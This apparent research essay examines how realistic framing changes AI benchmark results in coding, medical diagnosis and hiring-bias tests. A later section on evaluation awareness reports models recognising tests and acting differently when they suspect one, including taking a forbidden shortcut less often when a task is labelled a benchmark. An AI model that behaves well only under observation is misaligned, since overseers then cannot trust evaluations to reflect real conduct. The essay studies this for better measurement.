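GPT-5.4 then sorted the sentences of each benchmark description into fields. For a bug, the fields were the observed failure, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment and miscellaneous details. For a feature request, they were the feature, the motivation and miscellaneous details. GPT-5.4 also reworded the text as a casual instruction. Most tasks in the main test set keep only the problem itself, and about a quarter also keep the miscellaneous details. One task became "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

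Real requests may be more detailed than the messages the team kept. The team discarded 871 of its 1,589 candidate messages because the developer had not written them, and 523 of those were plans drafted by the coding tool Claude Code. An agent that starts from such a plan probably gets much more detail than one that starts from a message the developer wrote.

Seven models attempted each of 381 tasks three times. The table gives the average share solved, with changes in percentage points.

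| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Change on bug fixes | Change on feature requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
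| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average. None was among the strongest coding models of 2026, so the result may not hold for those.

The evidence that realistic requests change the ranking is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, and *RealSWE* reports a shift of 3.7 points between them, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. But that analysis counts a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts succeeded. Using the average rates in the table, the shift is only 1.5 points. The seven models also form 21 pairs, so one can easily stand out by chance.

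For four of the models, the team also separated the effect of wording from the effect of missing information. It first reworded the full description, then removed one field after another. The average changes were:

| Step | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording, all information kept | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove miscellaneous details (for bugs, also environment and steps to reproduce) | −1.8 | +0.7 |
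| Remove the desired behaviour (bugs) or the motivation (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |

The first row is the closest to an isomorphic pair, and none of its eight comparisons (four models, two types of task) was statistically significant. That does not rule out an effect, since the interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The change is also narrower than in most pairs, because the original description is already about a real repository and only its tone and form change.

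Most of the drop on bug fixes came from removing the description of the desired behaviour. In further tests with the two DeepSeek models, including it raised success by 6 to 10 points regardless of which other fields were present. So the models handled casual language well but often failed without a description of what the software should do.

An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, October 2025), also turned formal issue reports into queries like those developers type, using patterns from real interactions. According to *RealSWE*, the earlier benchmark's rewrites changed several properties of a description at once. A drop in its scores could therefore come from the style, the missing details or both, and the steps in the table above are needed to tell these apart.

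### What the hidden tests check

A shortened request is a fair test only if a competent programmer could still infer from it what the tests check. *Relic* (2026) states that "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a description asks for software that reads JSON files, a hidden test may use any valid JSON file but should not use a file in another format.

RealSWE may well break this rule in some tasks. Every SWE-bench Pro task includes a list of requirements describing the behaviour that its tests check. RealSWE merged this list into the description before sorting the sentences and removing fields, so the shortened request can omit behaviour that the tests check. The models still got the names and inputs of any functions that the original task specified. Reviewers checked that GPT-5.4 had sorted and reworded the sentences properly, but they did not check whether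 the shortened request still implied the tested behaviour.

Even the full descriptions often leave out something that the tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they covered functions that the description did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description does not give that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

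*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models to look for this fault in every task. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 failed solutions passed. Some of those solutions may still have been wrong, because forced loosening of the tests on unflagged tasks also let 29% of failed solutions pass.

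These faults create a gap between the two versions of a task when the original description contains a detail that the tests check but the rewritten request omits. If neither description mentions `get_annotation`, the model will probably fail both versions, leaving no gap. The same goes for a SWE-bench Pro task reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. To measure how often the faults create a gap, researchers could run Aggarwal and Hu's check on both versions of every RealSWE task, then calculate the drop in score separately for tasks whose tests still follow from the rewritten request.

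A model's memory of a task can distort this comparison in either direction. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that recognises a task can fill in details that the short request omits, which makes the loss from missing information look too small. If the rewording stops the model from recognising the task, the loss looks too large.

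Tasks written from scratch can also be underspecified. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE have underspecified descriptions, although the benchmark's developers wrote the tasks themselves and reviewed them. In the two cases it examines closely, every audited attempt still passed the official tests, because those tests did not check the ambiguous point. An omission therefore lowers a model's score only if a test depends on the missing detail.

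### Requirements that emerge in conversation

Developers who send a short request can usually add to it later, which RealSWE does not allow. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and a third benchmark, with each task presented in two ways. In one, the agent got the full description at the start. In the other, an AI model playing the user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code as it developed and added requirements one at a time. Both versions used the same final tests.

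| Model | Full description | Conversation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 |

The models attempted each full description only once, so the small change for Sonnet 4.6 could easily be chance. The losses for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are too large to be chance, but they may be larger than the losses on ordinary tasks would be, because Raghavendra and colleagues chose tasks for their complicated, layered requirements.

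Missing information explains some of the failures here too. When GPT-5.5 assigned causes to 287 failed attempts, about 12% of the labels were for a requirement that the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test. Around a third were for requirements that the agent had received but forgotten, and another third were for programming mistakes. The labels cannot explain the whole drop, since some are for tasks that the models would have failed even with the full description.

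The simulated user's manner made less difference. With a neutral user who explained the requirements when asked, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, still about 20 percentage points below their results with the full description. It also mattered when a model submitted its work. Kimi K2.6 usually did so after the user's first correction, before it had received the remaining requirements.

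### A full case report or an interview with a patient

Doctors have to ask for most of the information they use. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving AI models 1,000 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the first, the model got the patient's whole history and every test result, including images, and named a diagnosis. In the second, it got one sentence with the patient's age, sex and complaint, then had up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests.

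A second AI agent looked up each test the model ordered and returned the published result, or replied that none was available. The patient answered only the questions the model asked. An AI examiner graded each diagnosis as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the main results count partly correct answers as successes.

| Model | Full case | Interview | Loss in points | Widest possible 95% interval | Diagnosis from GLM's interview |
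|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 32 to 41 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 21 to 30 | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 20 to 30 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 31 to 42 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 29 to 39 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 29 to 39 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 24 to 35 | 44.9% |

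Ravenda and colleagues plot an interval for each loss but don't print its limits. The ranges in the table come from the formula for paired results, using the largest number of discordant cases that the two accuracies allow, so the actual intervals should be no wider. All seven losses are far too large to be due to chance.

The losses also differ between models. GPT-6 Luna ranked first with the full case but third in the interviews, losing 1.8 logits compared with 1.2 for GLM 5.3 Flash and 1.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A single context effect for all models cannot explain these differences, so the interview seems to require abilities that the full case does not. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern. Success fell by about 20% on average when models had to gather the evidence themselves, and GPT-5-mini fell behind two models it had beaten on complete cases.

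It would be wrong to call these losses context effects, because the interview adds several tasks:

- The model has to choose its questions and tests.
- It has to combine answers scattered over as many as 50 turns.
- It has to decide when it knows enough.

The full case also contains more information than a doctor would have at the start. It shows which tests the treating doctors thought worth ordering, and some of the results, such as those from a biopsy, may settle the diagnosis.

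Stopping too soon does not seem to be the main problem, since interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than those that ended in a correct one. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B typically used nearly all of the 50 turns allowed, so the limit may have prevented some correct diagnoses.

To separate gathering facts from interpreting them, Ravenda and colleagues gave the other models transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews with its diagnoses removed. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4 (last column of the table), and the three weakest models recovered about two thirds or more of their losses. The researchers conclude that weak models do badly in interviews mostly because they fail to obtain the evidence.

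That conclusion is plausible, but the transcripts contained more than facts. They included GLM's written interpretations of X-rays and other images, which would help a model that reads images poorly. GLM's questions also revealed which diseases it was checking for. If it asked about a particular exposure and then ordered the matching blood test, a weaker model could infer the disease from that sequence.

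The experiment leaves most of the stronger models' loss unexplained. GPT-6 Luna recovered only 9 of the 36.5 points it had lost, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 4 of 25. GLM may have missed important facts, or models may reason worse from a long conversation than from an orderly report. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the transcripts differ from the full case in both content and form.

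Memorisation could also widen the gap, because a model is more likely to recognise a published case from the full report than from a one-sentence referral. The cases date from 1992 to 2026, so comparing a model's losses on cases published before and after its training cutoff would show how much memorisation contributes.

### Patients with fixed facts

The simulated patient in Hx2Dx words its answers during the interview, so two models that ask the same thing may get slightly different replies. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this variation. It stores each case as a structured record of symptoms, history and diagnosis. One language model writes the patient's possible statements in advance, and another only selects from them during the interview. The patient therefore cannot invent a symptom, and people can review all the statements before testing.

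The cases include 1.3 million artificial ones, about 68,000 from a US hospital and 415 from published reports of mostly rare or unusual illness. Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet reported results for any model, but they propose ways to score a model's questions as well as its diagnosis. In one example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks. A model that asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and vision can find an inflamed artery that may cause blindness, while one that asks only about stress, screen time, drinking water and family history diagnoses a tension headache.

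One of the scores gives credit for a correct diagnosis only if the model also asked about enough of the relevant symptoms. This guards against lucky guesses, but it may penalise a model that needs only one decisive question.

MTDiag also departs from real practice. For patients admitted to hospital, it keeps only cases where the final diagnosis matched one the emergency doctors had already made, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. The model that selects statements could also pick one that doesn't answer the question. A low score might then reflect missing information, as it does when the simulated user in SWE-INTERACT fails to mention a requirement.

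Separating the facts from the wording makes it possible to change how a patient talks while keeping the illness the same. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, did something close to this with 85 cases and five models, though their patient made up its wording as it went along. They changed one aspect of the patient's behaviour at a time:

| Patient's behaviour | Average change in accuracy |
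|---|---|
| Speaks incoherently | +2.4 points |
| Withholds facts | −9.9 points |
| Invents symptoms | −22.4 points |

Incoherent speech did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, but incoherent patients rambled and so revealed slightly more facts, which means the amount of information was not quite constant. Invented symptoms lowered accuracy the most, and asking more questions did not restore it. When patients both invented symptoms and withheld facts, accuracy fell by 38.6 points, more than the sum of the drops from each behavior alone.

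Luo and colleagues kept only the cases that at least one model could diagnose with a cooperative patient, which can exaggerate later losses. The exaggeration is probably small here, since a large one should have lowered the results for incoherent patients as well.

### Stricter versions of these comparisons

The next table orders the comparisons from the nearest to a strict pair to the furthest, following the degrees of change described earlier.

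| Comparison | What changes | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| RealSWE, all information kept | Tone and form of the request | Close to a strict pair |
| MedDialBench, clear or incoherent patient | How the patient talks, and slightly how much | Close to a strict pair, but both versions are interviews |
| RealSWE, shortened requests | Wording and information | Same code and tests, with possible gaps in the task |
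| *Saving SWE-Bench* | Several properties of the request at once | Probably similar to the shortened RealSWE requests |
| Hx2Dx, full case or GLM's interview | Form, available facts and hints from GLM | Partly a different task |
| SWE-INTERACT | The agent must also draw out, remember and combine requirements | Different task |
| Hx2Dx, full case or own interview | The model must also choose questions and tests, and decide when to stop | Different task |
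| MTDiag | The same additions, with the patient's statements fixed | Different task from diagnosing a full record |

Effect sizes can be compared when they come from the same items. On the same 192 bugs, removing the desired behaviour from the description lowered four models' scores by 8 points on average, while rewording did not lower them. With the same 85 patients, withholding facts reduced performance far more than muddled speech did. The losses were 25 to 37 points in Hx2Dx and 4 to 8 in RealSWE, but this doesn't show that context has a several times larger effect in medicine than in coding, because the studies used different models and marking methods, and only the medical models had to find the missing facts.

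A stricter medical study could give each model the same case in four forms:

1. A written report with every fact.
2. A finished interview transcript with every fact, in neutral questions and answers.
3. The same transcript, one answer at a time, with no choice of questions.
4. An interview that the model conducts itself.

Only the first two forms make an isomorphic pair, and a difference between them would show the effect of presenting the case as a conversation. Comparing the second form with the third would show how much worse models do when facts arrive gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a way to build this third kind of version, by splitting a complete instruction, such as a school arithmetic problem, into pieces and revealing them over several turns, starting with the general aim. In the last form, the model must also choose which questions to ask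 and when to stop, and it may fail to obtain some facts.

The same four forms would work for coding, with a full specification in place of the case report and a simulated user in place of the patient. In both fields, researchers should check that the first three forms contain everything the marking depends on. For the fourth, they should record which facts the model received. They could then separate out the attempts in which the model had every necessary fact and still failed.

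## Results for bias and other behaviour that may depend on looking like a test

In the coding and medical studies, hidden tests or published diagnoses determined whether a model had succeeded. A tendency, such as treating some job applicants worse than others, has no answer key. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to interview a particular applicant, so a single decision can't show bias. Researchers instead measure how a rate changes, which takes two comparisons.

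They first submit every résumé twice, changing only the applicant's name, and calculate the gap between the two interview rates. Then they repeat this in a realistic setting. The context effect is the difference between the two gaps. Here is an invented example:

| Version | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Realistic | 40% | 48% | 8 points |

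The setting widened the gap by 7 points. It also made the model stricter, lowering the overall interview rate from about 50% to 44%, but being stricter is not in itself unequal treatment.

If changing the name alters the decision on 10% of 400 résumés, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Interview rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for a gap. The setting must also not give a legitimate reason for treating the two groups differently, because that would be a hidden constraint like the one in the story about vans and crates.

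### Contrived tests and realistic writing

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) found some early evidence, in *Bias in Language Models*, that bare bias tests carry over poorly to realistic settings. They compared three contrived tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three writing tasks that people give to language models. They call evaluations based on such tasks RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

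In one contrived test, the model reads that a physician hired a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and has to work out who the pronoun refers to. A biased model does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other two tests use fragments such as "accountant is" and compare how likely the model is to continue with a male or a female word. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and short texts for English learners, each about a person in one of 40 occupations. The researchers then counted the pronouns.

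Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter one was the least biased on all three contrived tests. It was the least biased in only two of nine realistic comparisons, which applied three measures of bias to each of three writing tasks. Choosing among the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average. They found a similar pattern for Flan-PaLM and concluded that choosing the least biased model by the contrived tests did no better than chance.

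However, nine comparisons is a small sample. Even if they were independent, a test with a 50% chance of identifying the right model in each comparison would be right in two or fewer about 9% of the time. The two kinds of task are also far from isomorphic, since working out what a pronoun refers to and writing a story have hardly any steps in common.

The scores aren't quite comparable either. The researchers read the probabilities for the contrived tests directly from the model but estimated the others from a sample, which for Llama was 30 texts per occupation. One of the measures is the average imbalance between men and women, in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly balanced model would score 0 on the contrived test, but with 30 texts per occupation it would score about 0.15 on the stories by chance. So the study is a good reason to doubt contrived tests, but we can't tell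 from it how much of the disagreement comes from the setting.

### From an association to a decision

A contrived test may pick up a stereotype that a model has learned but does not act on. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measures stereotyped associations and their effect on decisions separately, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. It tests eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 1,032 prompts each.

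In the association test, the models divided 100 points of probability among ordered outcomes, such as how prestigious a university someone with a given surname had attended. Seven of the eight models gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. The difference was 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight also gave more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for equally rare surnames with no link to status, so rarity doesn't explain the result.

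For the decisions, the models scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate's evidence stayed the same while the surname changed. In five models, the difference between elite and common surnames was equivalent to zero within a preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations. Gemini was one of the five, despite its very strong association. The results for two others were too imprecise to judge. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations (p = 0.040).

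Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20. This is very weak evidence because, with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, and the decisions showed hardly any bias for an association to predict. The equivalence results are much better evidence because they show directly that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions.

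The main set of decisions showed no clear advantage for elite surnames, possibly because the prompts stated how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so a surname could make little difference. A smaller set without the weights also showed no clear advantage.

The form of the question also affected the associations found. When the models could answer that a surname was not enough information, four of them did so every time. Testing only that version would have shown no association in those four models, though three of them had shown a significant one when forced to answer.

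### Hiring prompts with company details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, come closest to a set of isomorphic pairs for a tendency. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology, with names that signalled the applicant's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The realistic version added the name, location and a description of the culture of a company such as Meta or General Motors, taken from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

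In the bare version, the instructions worked, and the racial gap in four open models was about 2 points or less. With Meta's details added, all four became biased. Mistral Small 24B changed the most, from 2 points to 11. The results for three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) depended on the rest of the prompt as well:

| Version | Racial gap |
|---|---|
| Bare, yes or no | Close to zero |
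| Meta's details, yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's details, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Meta's details, reasoning, top 10% only | The gap returns |

The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter rule. Every gap that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

Meta's page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might lead a model to favour some applicants. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also altered the open models' internal activations to suppress the patterns linked to race and gender, which usually brought the gap below 1 point. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to the applicants' race and gender rather than to some other quality of the names.

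Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

It is less clear why the added context has this effect. The company details make the prompt longer, and the length alone might weaken the instruction not to discriminate. A version padded with neutral text would test this. Even the realistic prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so they did not closely match real hiring, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

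Differences between the studies could explain why these results seem to conflict with the Chilean ones, where names hardly mattered. The hiring prompts did not specify what makes a good candidate, and a yes-or-no answer can flip for an applicant near the cut-off when a score would barely change. The groups and models also differed, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

### Prompts that resemble bias tests

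The hiring results have another possible explanation. A short prompt with a résumé, a name and a warning about discrimination looks a lot like a published bias test. Models may have learned to be even-handed specifically on such prompts. If so, the company details matter because they make the prompt look less like a test.

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how features of bias tests affect the pronouns that six open models use for people with attributes such as long hair or a moustache. They separately varied whether the prompt was phrased as an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. One version asks for the word that comes to mind on hearing an attribute, and its partner asks for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind.

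The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". If these probabilities go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift is (40 + 0 + 40)/2, or 40%. For most models, the average shift was around 50%. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, though not for Llama 3.1 8B. Test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models.

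The average is the share of probability that moved, although Gao and Kreiss describe it as a changed pronoun in roughly half of the cases. A model could go from 100% "he" to 55% "he", and "he" would still be its most likely pronoun. Asking for a pronoun instead of any word also changes the task, so the prompts that mention gender are not isomorphic to the others. Adding an instruction comes closer to changing only how test-like the wording is, and its effect was the smaller of the two. Comparing two equally neutral wordings would show how large a shift rewording alone produces.

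They also argue that the results can be explained without assuming the models know they are being tested. If the training data contain many bias tests with gender-neutral answers, a model may reproduce that pattern when a prompt has similar wording. The distinction matters little for interpreting a benchmark score, since in both cases the good behaviour may be confined to prompts that look like tests.

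Question layout also affects fairness scores. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, on questions from two fairness benchmarks in 22 layouts. The layouts differed only in how they presented the answer options and whether the answer came before the reasoning. With five runs per layout, layout accounted for a median of 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. Chance alone would produce about 19% with this many layouts and runs. These percentages compare layout only with random variation between runs, so they don't show that layout affects scores more than the choice of model or question does.

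Tang and colleagues also report that one model's bias score differed by a factor of 57 between layouts and changed sign. The scores were +0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratio is so large because the second score is practically zero, and the model was not really biased in the opposite direction. Still, a study that used one layout for the bare version of an item and another for the realistic version could mistake a change of this size for a context effect.

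They instead observe behaviour in conversation. Two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question, and one of them has an assigned identity, such as a Black physician. The researchers record how often a copy switches to its partner's answer after a disagreement, and whether that rate changes with the identity. Measuring this tendency doesn't require an answer key, though the conversation still starts from a test question.

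### Whether models recognise tests, and whether it matters

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 13 benchmarks from real use, and they scored above 0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models say they suspect a test much less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites an analysis of the internal state of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed.

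Several experiments have tried to measure that change by adding a sentence to the prompt, and their results differ:

- In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the models' bias in a task involving a donation.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line calling a task part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.
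- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they only stated that the agent was being evaluated. Naming what the evaluation was for made a substantial difference, and naming a false purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction.

Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also compared six models' safety decisions in evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. People usually worry about the reverse, that a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. The evaluations and the real situations were not isomorphic, so some of the gap may be because the evaluations were harder.

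Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Both statements may have reduced compliance by making the requests seem more serious, rather than by changing whether the models thought they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in real use, but this comparison doesn't support that.

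### Varying realism and test cues separately

A bare item usually differs from its realistic partner in both its setting and its resemblance to a test. To separate the two, researchers can add a test cue to both versions, which gives four cells. The table shows what the gaps in the invented hiring example might look like under each explanation:

| Version | Gap without cue | Gap with a note that this is a bias test |
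|---|---|---|
| Bare | 1 point | 1 point |
| Realistic, if the bare gap is small because the model recognises a test | 8 points | 2 points |
| Realistic, if the company details themselves cause the bias | 8 points | 8 points |

If the cue removes most of the bias from the realistic version, test recognition could explain most of the original context effect. If the cue changes nothing, the setting is the more likely cause, provided the model didn't disregard the cue. The cue should state that the test is for bias, since Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a general announcement may have no effect. Each version also needs a control sentence of similar length and seriousness that doesn't mention a test. Otherwise, an effect like the one Nayan and colleagues found could be mistaken for test recognition.

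Researchers can also work in the other direction and remove test-like features from the bare version. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how to cross the two factors, using four sets of prompts:

| | From a test | From real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Published benchmark questions | Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual layout | Opening lines from a dialogue test | Users' requests as written |

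She trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from users' requests. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the dialogue lines, so it had learned to detect layout. A classifier trained on all four sets mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This classifier may still have learned to recognise the style of one dialogue collection, since all the casual test items came from it.

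When Nayan and colleagues used the same four sets to test whether 32 models could tell tests from real use, the best score was 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the best model on ordinary transcripts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. So much of the time when these small open models seem to recognise tests, they are recognising layout. A study of bias would therefore need to write the bare hiring question both as a form with lettered options and as a casual message, with the same facts in each.

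For agents, cues that suggest a test can come from the environment as well as the text. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes how realistic the task is from how realistic the environment is, such as how the user and the tools respond. It takes its real examples from staff use of Claude Code. A plausible task in an artificial environment may still look like a test, so researchers should also vary task realism and environment realism separately.

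Asking the model afterwards whether it thought an item was a test, as the UK team does, is a useful check that the cues worked. The answer can't replace the four cells, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of detection, behaviour and control, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant.

Comparing the four cells takes a lot of data. In the table's second row, the cue lowers the realistic gap by 6 points and leaves the bare gap unchanged. With 400 résumés, the standard error of that contrast would be about 3.1 points, so even this large effect would fall just short of significance. With 1,600 résumés, the standard error would be half as large.

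Karvonen and Marks's prompts would suit this design. In their results, asking for reasoning removed the gap, and restricting interviews to the top 10% brought it back. That restriction hardly makes a prompt look less like a test, so recognising a test probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

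## What a pair result supports about performance in real use

If a model solves van problems as often as it solves the matching equations, a delivery firm still has to assume a good deal more before it lets the model tell customers when their parcels will arrive. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed argument-based validation, a way of listing such assumptions in which every step from test answers to a decision needs its own evidence. According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), Kane thought that people who use test scores make at least three inferences: scoring, generalisation and extrapolation. They often then make a decision, such as whether to admit a university applicant.

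| Step | What the delivery firm infers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score shows how many answers were right. | The marking program rejects "three hours after 9:00". |
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on other items like these. | The 200 pairs come from only 20 templates. |
| Extrapolation | The model will estimate real arrival times well. | Real roads have traffic, and customers give wrong addresses. |
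| Decision | The firm should let the model send the times to customers. | The model's mistakes cost more than a dispatcher's wages. |

An isomorphic pair tests the first part of extrapolation, from a bare task to the same task in a setting, but not the rest, from a three-sentence story to a working day at the depot. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses "generalisation" for whether results hold in other experimental settings, so the pair could also be called a test of generalisation. Either label is fine as long as a pair result isn't counted as evidence for the whole of extrapolation.

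Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to AI benchmarks and put its logic in one line:

M ∧ A → I

A measurement supports an inference only together with certain assumptions. The recommended approach is to define the inference, state the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. The delivery firm might start with "the model can handle our delivery calculations". That requires, among other things, that the model can handle stories as well as equations, and that it can handle missing addresses. A pair study with a negligible gap supports the first condition but does not test the second. The firm should therefore narrow its claim to "the model works out arrival times as well from short, complete descriptions as from equations", or collect evidence about incomplete descriptions.

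Many benchmarks fail at the stage of defining the inference. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarises 42 researchers' review of 445 benchmarks. About half set out to test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so most gave readers little basis for even the generalisation step. Adding a contextual version that puts the items into stories would not fix a benchmark that leaves "reasoning" undefined, because both scores would be hard to interpret.

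### What a new setting leaves untested

Real tasks are usually longer than test items. Suppose a dispatcher's plan for the day takes 20 calculations and a single mistake spoils it. If a model gets 98% of single calculations right and its mistakes are independent, it gets 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of plans right. At 96%, it gets 44% right. A context effect of 2 points per calculation, which many teams would call negligible, would lower the share of correct plans by about 23 points. The loss would be smaller if the model corrected some of its mistakes. Forgetting earlier requirements, as coding agents did in SWE-INTERACT, would increase it.

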